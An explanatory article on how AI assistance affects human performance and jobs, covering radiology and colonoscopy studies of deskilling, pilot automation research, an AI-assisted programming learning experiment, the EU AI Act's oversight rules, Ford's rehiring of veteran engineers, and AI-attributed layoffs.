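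Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the odds of disease at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The AI gives a score that is three times as common in patients with the disease as in those without. If the score were independent evidence, it would raise the odds to 3 to 4, or 43%. But the AI is reacting mostly to the same shadow. Among patients with such a shadow, the score might be only 1.2 times as common in those with the disease, so the correct estimate would be 23%. A radiologist who treats the score as independent, but gives it half the weight that independent evidence would deserve, arrives at 30%, which is still too high.

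Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that it is best to send most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. The Swedish trial took a similar but more cautious approach, in which the AI decided how much human attention each image got but did not handle any image alone. Lång expects that there would be many more false positives without a radiologist.

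Differences between the two studies may explain why advice seemed to help more in the Swedish one, where radiologists found more cancers with AI marks on the images. Those radiologists had one question to answer, had to form their own view first, and had a standing instruction for the most suspicious images. The chest experiment also used an academic algorithm from 2019, and better predictions might help more. Advice can save time in some settings: EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy* describes a 2026 study in which radiologists read faster with AI, but no more accurately.

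### Chest scans in the English health service

In July 2023 the National Health Service (NHS) in England launched a £21 million programme to introduce AI for chest scans in 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, the organizations that run its hospitals. The NHS hoped to speed up diagnosis, reduce backlogs and relieve staff. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* reports on the roll-out, which Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues followed through interviews, meetings and documents.

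| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three networks studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | From May 2024 at some sites |
| Trusts using the tools | | 24 of 66 by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

The technology itself caused little of the delay. Networks of trusts chose a tool together but had no legal authority to sign contracts for their members. Each network received four to nine bids, and some losing suppliers questioned the decision or brought legal challenges. Each trust then had its own approval forms and committees, and some committees met rarely. Engineers often had to connect the software separately to each trust's computer systems.

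Staff shortages were one reason trusts bought AI, but they also slowed its introduction, because clinicians had little time for bids, safety assessments and training. Trusts with a dedicated project manager made better progress. Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026) reports that in trusts without one, local specialists and sometimes clinicians did the work on top of their jobs or left those jobs to do it. Estimates of minutes saved per scan don't include any of this work.

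The programme's design also limited how much time it could save. Staff had to complete their own assessment before looking at the AI's, so the tools could not shorten the reading. In most networks, the tools mainly moved suspicious images to the front of the queue.

*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at five English trusts that switched AI prioritization on or off at random from day to day and analysed 93,326 chest X-rays. With it on, the median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34. But the median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed scan that usually comes next, was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for their diagnosis with AI and 46 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

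Thirteen hours is about 1% of a 45-day wait, so even a perfect handover would have changed little. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza told UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the trial. Patients still need a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a specialists' meeting. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the whole trial had one that quickly. In an earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32 without AI reordering the queue.

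The trial also suggests how much checking such tools could create. The AI and the radiologist's report disagreed on at least one finding in 30% of the X-rays. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements and found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's summary gives 24%, which appears to include cases that nobody reviewed.) But in 53 patients later diagnosed with lung cancer, the AI had flagged an X-ray that the radiologist reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis.

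The second phase of the roll-out's evaluation found that after adopting AI, some trusts followed up more patients and others fewer, and the evaluators could not say why. Overall costs were lower than just before the tools arrived, but the health gain was negligible and trusts' spending records had notable gaps. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the tools' effect. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt. Staff liked the tools and valued the reassurance of a second opinion, but the long-term effects on their training and skills are still unknown.

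### Demand for radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said, "We should stop training radiologists now." He thought it obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. The forecast was close on narrow tasks, since a 2019 algorithm beat most of the radiologists in the chest experiment. By 2020, according to Agarwal and colleagues, 55 companies offered 119 AI products for radiology, but most supported radiologists rather than replacing them.

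The shortage of radiologists continues. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* cites a 2023 census of radiologists, according to which the NHS spent a record £276 million on outside companies, extra sessions and temporary staff to get scans read. In April 2025, a typical patient sent for a chest X-ray by a family doctor in England waited two days for the report, and the typical wait for a chest CT scan was 15 days. In March 2026, Woznitza and colleagues still described a chronic shortage of radiologists and a growing workload.

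Despite these figures, AI may have reduced the need for staff, because the shortage might have been worse without it. But reading images is only part of the job, and the number of images keeps growing. New guidelines also recommend breast screening for women in their 40s and early 70s, which will add to the reading that AI might reduce. Training a radiologist takes years, so a country that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would now have fewer people to read scans and no quick way to find more.

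## Endoscopists and the loss of unaided skill

Staff in English hospitals liked having an AI system's second opinion on chest scans. A second opinion protects patients only while the doctor can still form a sound first one. Colonoscopy is one of the few kinds of work in which researchers have tested how well people perform without AI after growing used to it.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Researchers judge endoscopists by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of endoscopists with higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer later. AI software analyses the camera's picture and draws a box around anything that resembles a growth. Hospitals buy it to find more adenomas. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap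 in Colorectal Cancer*, it makes examinations roughly 10 to 35 seconds longer.

### Four Polish clinics

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was 28 years. The clinics installed AI software between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomized trial. After that, whether the software was on depended on the date of the examination, so the same doctors regularly worked without it.

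Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the software arrived with those from roughly the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after installation to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
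| Examinations that found an adenoma | 226 | 145 | 186 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5). If the rate had stayed at 28.4%, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients instead of 145. Differences in the patients' age and sex did not explain the fall.

The last column of the table raises a further problem. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before they ever used AI. Within the trial period, they found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI looks helpful if only that period is considered. The gap between 28.4% and 25.3% could be chance. But Budzyń and colleagues argue that if working with AI makes doctors worse without it, trials of this kind exaggerate its benefit, because they compare doctors using AI with doctors whose unaided skill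 has declined.

### Objections to the Polish result

The clinics were much busier in the second period. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and the second figure excludes the first 100 at each clinic. Doctors may hurry when they examine so many more people. The researchers list this as a possible distortion, but they could not check it because they had no record of how long each doctor spent looking.

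The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but they could adjust only for what the clinics had recorded, and the reason for the examination was missing for more than a third of patients.

Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, saw its rate fall by 12 percentage points. The rate for the five female endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance. But rates also fell at the two clinics that started lowest, where regression alone would have raised them.

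Budzyń and colleagues say they chose a short window to limit the chance that detection drifted for other reasons, since experienced doctors' skills hardly change in a few months. But if skills are that stable, doctors with 28 years of experience are unlikely to have lost theirs between December and March. A drop in attention is more plausible than deskilling, and the researchers themselves suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less focused and feel less responsible when they work without it. In an earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues, endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the image when AI was on.

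The doctors did not find fewer advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer. They found 6.2 per 100 examinations before and 6.3 after, though the study was too small to rule out a rise or fall of up to half. Replying to letters in the journal, three of the researchers described their work as a source of hypotheses and called for proper trials.

### What AI adds while it is on

Trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy mostly show higher detection. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* pools 48 randomized trials with 38,986 patients. Doctors using ENDO-AID, the system the Polish clinics used, were 26% more likely to find an adenoma (plausible range 14% to 40%). In the Polish data, the advantage on AI days was about 13%.

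A large American study makes it less likely that such gains come only from weakened comparison groups. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies in a study that gave AI devices to randomly selected veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 hospitals with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 hospitals without them, according to *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026). The difference between the two changes is 4.9 percentage points. The study did not equip the comparison hospitals, so doctors there, unlike the Polish doctors, had not been switching between aided and unaided work.

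Very skilled endoscopists seem to gain less from AI. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, a randomized trial, highly experienced doctors found no more adenomas with AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* (Hsu, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), a randomized trial of 1,356 people in Taiwan, found AI no worse than unaided examination. AI was better only among patients with a positive stool test, where the extra finds were mostly tiny adenomas. AI also leads doctors to remove roughly 11% to 39% more harmless growths, and no randomized trial has yet shown that it prevents cancers or deaths.

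### Later tests without AI

*Augmentation or erosion* found only the Polish study as direct evidence on whether doctors keep their skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since tested the question differently. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies as each worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

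| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. After adjustment for the kinds of patients they saw, the less experienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained lasting skill from AI nor lost any.

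The trial can't rule out a lasting loss among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. By a rough conversion of the published odds, their unaided rate could have fallen by as much as 5 points or risen by 2. Three of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The less experienced group also gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, which might have hidden a loss.

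The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If reliance on the software makes doctors search less carefully, that habit might fade once they stop using it. Hospitals that keep using AI are closer to the Polish situation, because their doctors would have to work without it at short notice if it failed.

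A Japanese hospital also mixed aided and unaided work, putting AI in half of its examination rooms and dividing patients equally between rooms with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over the three years to the end of 2023. Doctors who had started with high detection rates even seemed to improve, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a large, lasting loss of skill is unlikely, but a temporary loss remains possible.

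### Bainbridge's irony

The worry that automation weakens the people who supervise it is older than medical AI. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about factories, power stations and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave the operator the parts they cannot work out how to automate. The operator then watches the machine and takes over when it fails.

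Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than the old job did, because something has already gone wrong by then, yet the operator has had less practice. Bainbridge compares how two people change a plant's output. An experienced operator makes a few actions and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. A once-skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may perform like the beginner, and then can't tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own poor control.

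Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Bainbridge called the job of monitoring such a display "very boring but very responsible". Operators also have no good way to check a computer that decides faster than they can and uses more information, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

In colonoscopy, the hard cases left to the doctor are the growths the software misses. Some are sessile serrated lesions, which are often flat and look quite different from ordinary adenomas. The veterans' hospitals did not find more of these lesions with AI, and the Polish study did not count them in its detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues agree that any loss of skill could be greater for these lesions because spotting them takes more mental effort, but nobody in these studies tested that. Endoscopists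 still steer the camera and look at every picture, so they get far more practice than control-room operators, which may be one reason the evidence of deskilling is so mixed.

### What airline pilots forget

Aviation has the longest record of measuring such losses. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, but only two said they ever practised with all the automatic flight controls off.

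The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. When they steered without the autopilot, most stayed on course, although they strayed from the assigned speed more often in some phases of flight. They did worse at the mental tasks the flight computer normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, choosing the next navigation step and recognizing a failed instrument. When they navigated without the computer, they missed 5 of 32 altitude assignments by more than 300 feet, and those five errors averaged 4,686 feet. None of the 16 pilots had recently practised this kind of navigation.

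Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots every two minutes or so what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, they were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on the mental tasks. The simulator sessions had no earlier baseline, so they can't show how much skill each pilot had lost. The results suggest that staying mentally involved matters more than keeping their hands on the controls.

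*Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual instrument landing, and its results were less reassuring about manual skill than those of Casner and colleagues. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two studies probably disagree because they measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation, while the later study averaged how far pilots strayed from the landing path, which picks up smaller lapses. Airlines had not assigned the pilots to long-haul or short-haul work at random, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap in precision.

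### Skills that people never acquire

The doctors and pilots in these studies had learned to work unaided before automation arrived. Bainbridge saw that the first people to supervise an automated plant relied on skills from their years of manual work, which later operators could not be expected to have. Veterans who have lost a skill need practice, but the people who replace them when they retire or lose their jobs need to be taught it.

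Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them with unfamiliar work. They did the research under a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, so the result went against the company's commercial interest. They randomly assigned 52 programmers to write two short programs with or without a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using Trio, a software library none of them had used before. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been programming for at least seven years.

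Participants with AI learned less on average, scoring 50% on the quiz compared with 67% for those without it, according to Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The group with AI took about 23 minutes and the other group about 25, a difference that could easily be chance.

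The time saved with AI depended on how hard the rest of the task was. In a pilot with 20 people, the group with AI was significantly faster because those without it got stuck on ordinary Python details unrelated to Trio. After Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints about those details, the advantage shrank to two minutes.

The participants used the assistant in quite different ways:

| How they used AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
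|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who gave the whole task to AI finished about five minutes sooner than the average person without AI, but they would have struggled to check the work they submitted. Those who asked AI only about concepts scored about as well as people without it. The groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so more curious people may simply have asked better questions and remembered more.

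The quiz came minutes after the task, so it doesn't show what participants would know a month later. They had also been told to work as fast as they could, which is a poor way to learn. People who set out to learn may gain from AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI while studying scored higher on a test. A single session raised the scores of students without AI by about one standard deviation, a large gain, and AI added roughly a quarter of that. The advantage was still there a week later. The researchers caution that students with AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test.

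Trainee endoscopists face the same choice between learning and getting help. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (Altal, Jadallah and colleagues, 2026) pooled randomized trials and found that AI raises trainees' adenoma detection. But an editorial on the veterans' study warned that the software could become a crutch that hides trainees' weaknesses until someone takes it away, and asked when in training they should get it. Pedersen and colleagues would give the tool to trainees first, since they benefit most. That advice puts today's patients ahead of trainees' later skill, and Pedersen and colleagues' data are too limited to show how much of that skill is at risk.

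### What oversight asks of a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to ignore or override the output and stop the system. The article names automation bias as something they should stay aware of. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a level of unaided skill or requires anyone to test it.

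An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports. One reason for the delay was that companies still lacked the technical standards they needed to turn the legal duties into working procedures.

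Rejecting a false alarm is much easier than catching a growth the software missed. An endoscopist who sees a box around a harmless fold of the bowel can look again and ignore it. If the software draws no box around a flat growth, the doctor has nothing to override and will find the growth only by searching as carefully as if the software were not there. Security analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial had the same weakness. Even with a stop button, training on the system and full authority to disagree, staff will still miss errors of this kind if they have stopped looking.

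### Do the remedies work?

Several doctors have proposed regular work without AI. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who let AI take over one part of a task may use their attention better elsewhere, for example on reaching blind spots in the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals let unaided skills lapse. They recommend scheduled periods with the AI off and separate records of how well doctors do with and without it. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov recommend AI-free sessions for trainees. Neither letter reports a test of its proposal.

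The Polish clinics came close to testing AI-free days by accident. Their doctors worked without AI in 648 of the 1,382 later examinations, nearly half, yet their unaided detection still fell. If that fall was real, AI-free days alone are not enough. The Japanese doctors had a similar mix and kept their skill. Bainbridge's account suggests that feedback might be missing, because this kind of knowledge grows through use and feedback together. Endoscopists usually learn that they overlooked an adenoma only if another examination finds it or a cancer appears.

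Airlines could rotate staff between jobs that involve more and less manual work. *Flying the Needles* recommends letting pilots fly both long-haul and short-haul routes. Its finding that recent practice matters most supports the idea, but the study did not test whether rotating pilots improves their skills. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast reactions requires a realistic one.

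Planted test cases can measure whether people are still paying attention. The phishing trial used them this way, but only in a single short session, so it can't show whether regular tests keep people attentive. Bainbridge also warned against deliberately making a machine fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting a case with a known answer among real ones avoids some of that problem, as long as people know that the errors are tests.

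Having people judge each case before they see the AI's answer keeps them practising, but none of the studies here measured whether it preserves their skill. The Swedish breast screening trial and the English chest-scan programme both used this rule, but only the Swedish trial reduced the reading workload.

If AI raises detection by about 5 points, as in the veterans' hospitals, doctors who practise without it will find adenomas in about five fewer patients per 100 examinations. Suppose practice fully prevents a 6-point loss of unaided skill, and that this skill matters only when the software is down, in 1% of examinations. Practising in more than about 1.2% of examinations would then cause more missed adenomas than it prevents. If doctors also search less carefully while the AI is on, as the lower Polish rate on AI days may suggest, far more practice would be worthwhile.

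## Ford's quality engineers and job cuts made ahead of the gains

Ford Motor Company had lost some of the people with the knowledge it needed. On 24 June 2026 Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that the company had mistakenly expected AI to produce a high-quality vehicle once given the design requirements, and had not paid enough attention to its most experienced engineers. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, a reprint of Bloomberg's report, states that Ford brought in 350 veteran engineers, whom it calls "gray beards", over three years.

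The veterans run weekly reviews to look for likely failures in a design before it reaches a factory, according to *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026). They also train younger colleagues and have reprogrammed the AI tools.

### Who the 350 engineers are

According to several headlines, Ford rehired its engineers after AI failed, but accounts differ on how many had worked there before. Bloomberg wrote that many were former employees and that others came from suppliers. Moore (2026) wrote in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality* that Ford rehired "some 300". The Next Web titled its article *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026), but wrote in the text that the company had rehired, newly hired or promoted them. In a later statement, quoted by Rosenholtz in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added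 the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent" and did not mention returning staff. Engineers promoted from within had never left, so the number who came back could be well below 350.

It is also unclear why the experienced engineers left. Quartz, citing the BBC, reports that many left before Ford could use their knowledge. Ford has shed about 5,300 salaried positions since 2020, according to The Next Web, which found Poon vague about the reasons. Even if all 350 engineers had held one of those positions, they would account for less than 7% of the total. None of the executives quoted in these reports said that Ford had dismissed engineers because AI could do their work. Ford has, however, admitted that it let experience go and expected its tools to make up for it.

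Ford uses several AI systems, and Poon's admission was about the tools that work from design requirements. Ford also has cameras, many of them ordinary smartphones, that check hoses and electrical connections on the assembly line and alert the operator to a fault. It uses them in 33 plants and presents them as a success. As part of the fix, Ford also added over 100,000 AI-powered tests for vehicle software.

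### Recalls and the J.D. Power ranking

On 25 June Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's Initial Quality Study, a survey of American car owners. A year earlier it had ranked tenth, with quality below the industry average. Owners reported 152 problems per 100 Fords. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, so it doesn't count parts that fail later.

The timing is not clear evidence that the engineers caused Ford's improvement. Ford had been hiring them for about two years when it ranked tenth. A delay is plausible because new designs take years to reach customers, but Ford also made other changes. In 2023 it put engineering, manufacturing, suppliers and quality under Galhotra, and it later set up a 40-person software quality team and added the cameras and tests. Its ranking also depends on how well other brands did.

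Recalls have not clearly improved. Ford had issued 51 by late June 2026, compared with 90 by July of the year before, but the 51 covered more than 11 million vehicles. Galhotra called recalls a "lagging indicator" because they often concern cars built years earlier. For the same reason, nobody can blame the record number of recalls in 2025 on Ford's use of AI without knowing when and how Ford designed each faulty part.

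Chief executive Jim Farley says lower warranty and recall costs have already saved Ford hundreds of millions of dollars. Ford has not said how much of that came from the veterans' work, but they would not need to prevent many defects to be worth their pay. If each costs Ford $200,000 a year, all 350 cost $70 million a year. A single 2025 recall of nearly 700,000 crossovers led to an estimated charge of $570 million, enough to pay them for about eight years.

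### Cutting before measuring

Other companies have cut staff without evidence that AI had made them more productive. The research firm Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Among the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% reported cutting staff (Angelo, 2026, *AI isn’t paying off in the way companies think*). Companies with high returns from the technology had cut staff about as often as those with small returns or worse results than before.

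If companies cut jobs because AI had already taken over the work, those with the best results should have cut more often. The rates were nearly equal, which suggests that most cuts did not follow from a measured gain. The survey doesn't show that the cuts caused the poor returns. Helen Poitevin of Gartner told *Fortune* that the companies with high returns were not the ones making AI-related cuts, but that is hard to reconcile with the similar rates. She also said the cuts were mostly small and one-time. A separate Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in October 2025 found that only 20% had reduced staff while adopting AI, so the 80% figure does not apply to every department.

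Mark Ma, who studies business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues looked for the same pattern in the AI investments and layoffs that US listed companies announced over five years. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Ma describes how announcements of layoffs caused by AI became more frequent as announcements of AI investment did. Some companies began to lay people off before they invested, to free up money for AI. Ma concludes that these managers treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy.

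The researchers, whose project covers more than 3,200 firms, also analysed millions of employee reviews on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole. In the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, an interview from June 2026, Ma says that employees' feelings about AI helped to explain how productive a firm was, while managers' optimism had no real correlation with productivity.

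Ma's explanation is that people who fear for their jobs use AI less well, so layoffs reduce the gain they were supposed to deliver. This is plausible, but the causation could run the other way, since workers at a firm that is already struggling have good reason to expect layoffs and may blame AI for them. Glassdoor reviewers are also not a random sample of employees. The finding about managers has a simpler explanation. The project draws on earnings calls, where executives have reason to sound optimistic to investors about AI, whatever it has done for their firm.

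### Cuts that companies wanted anyway

Employers also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, called this "AI washing" in February 2026 and said it existed alongside real displacement, though he did not know in what proportion. The University of Sydney's *Meta and Microsoft have joined the tech layoff tsunami* (2026) argues that technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, now face financial pressure, and find AI a more acceptable reason for layoffs than their own mistakes. Meta, for example, announced in March that it would close its virtual-reality platform Horizon World. The division behind it had 15,000 employees, and layoffs there may reflect a failed product.

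The usual figures for AI layoffs can't settle this, because they rely on the reasons employers give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 75,321 job cuts announced by US employers in November 2026, up 71% from October (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Employers attributed 28% of them to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). From January to November, they blamed AI for 142,393 cuts, fewer than one in 1,000 American jobs, according to a Chinese summary of the same count, 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026).

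In November AI accounted for 20,992 job cuts, more than 16 times as many as in October, when the figure must have been about 1,300. A few large employers can produce such a jump by announcing plans that run for years, without a matching improvement in AI's ability to replace people. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to cut its supply staff by 20% to 30% through automation by 2030. The size of that cut depends on a forecast of what automation will do.

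AI's share of announced job cuts rose from roughly 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026, while the total fell by 41%. Employers would produce this pattern if they made the same cuts as before but now attributed them to AI. But it could also arise if AI caused more cuts while other causes faded, and the 2025 total included large federal government cuts.

If Particle News' *Goldman Sachs finds AI layoff announcements now drive stock declines* summarizes the bank's work correctly, companies that announced cuts had faster growth in debt and capital spending than their industry peers, and slower profit growth. Those are ordinary reasons to cut costs. In a survey described in CPA Practice Advisor's *69% of Employees Think 'AI Layoffs' Are Just an Excuse*, most workers said they thought AI was an excuse for layoffs, but they were guessing at their employers' motives.

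Some job cuts are due to AI even though AI hasn't taken over the work. Microsoft and Meta, which are both spending heavily on data centres, have said they needed to reduce staff to free up cash. Their layoffs don't show how productive the remaining employees are.

Asking which work has changed is one way to tell the cases apart. Challenger and the labour-data company Lightcast say that an employer's plan must name that work, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). Baslandze and colleagues found little evidence among executives of near-term job losses from AI across the economy, though larger companies expected to cut jobs.

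### People whom employers asked back

If companies cut jobs too early, some should have to hire again. Three surveys suggest that many do, but each comes from a company with something to sell. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) describes a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, HRTechEdge's *AI Layoffs Backfire* reports one by Orgvue, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), an unsigned blog post, gives the method of one by SHL.

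| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half | 2,000 hiring managers | 29% of companies had rehired people for the same roles they had cut | Recruitment |
| Orgvue | Organizations, including some that cut jobs expecting savings from AI | 32% of those that cut jobs later had to rehire | Workforce-planning software |
| SHL | 2,036 workers in the US and UK, in June and July 2026 | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons said AI had cost them their job and the same employer had asked them back | Assessments of job candidates and staff |

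The SHL figure can't be an accurate count of workers replaced by AI. The United States has well over 150 million workers, and 19% of them would be more than 28 million. Challenger has counted 214,218 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023. Its count leaves out unannounced layoffs, but it is unlikely to have missed more than 99% of AI cuts. Respondents may have understood "replaced by AI" very broadly, or people who had been replaced may have been more likely to answer. The survey is more useful for what workers say they would want before going back. Of those an employer had asked back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted assurances about their job security. Only 8% of workers replaced by AI would refuse to return.

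Managers surveyed by Robert Half gave reasons similar to Ford's. About 40% said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, 38% had underestimated how much human quality control they would need, and 35% were disappointed by the productivity gains. These managers regretted some cuts, but the survey doesn't show how many jobs they restored, so a company that cut 500 jobs and refilled five could count as having rehired.

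Companies also rehired people after layoffs long before generative AI, and none of these results includes a normal rehiring rate for comparison. A study published in November 2025, covering 2.4 million workers at 142 companies, found a steady rise in rehiring. That is better evidence that the practice is growing, but it does not establish that AI had taken the jobs.

Two forecasts are often confused with these findings. The research firm Forrester predicted in late 2025 that companies would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI, often by hiring cheaper workers abroad. Gartner predicts that employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they lay off because of AI by 2029.

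### Social Security's phone line

The US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits to about 74 million people, is a better-documented case. During 2025 it lost thousands of employees and put an AI phone agent on its national 800 number. Star Tribune's *Social Security pulls field office staff to answer overwhelmed phone line* (2025) shows that the staff cuts came from a government cost-cutting drive, not from an estimate of what the agent could do. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, promised faster service with a smaller workforce and relied on technology to provide it.

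Marcela Escobar-Alava, the agency's chief information officer under President Biden, told KFF Health News (*Social Security Praises Its New Chatbot*) that staff had already worked on such an agent but wanted to clean up the policy data behind it before using it. The new leadership launched it anyway. One caller, a former employee, asked how to prevent overpayments to a relative and got canned answers to other questions until the system failed and put the call through to a person.

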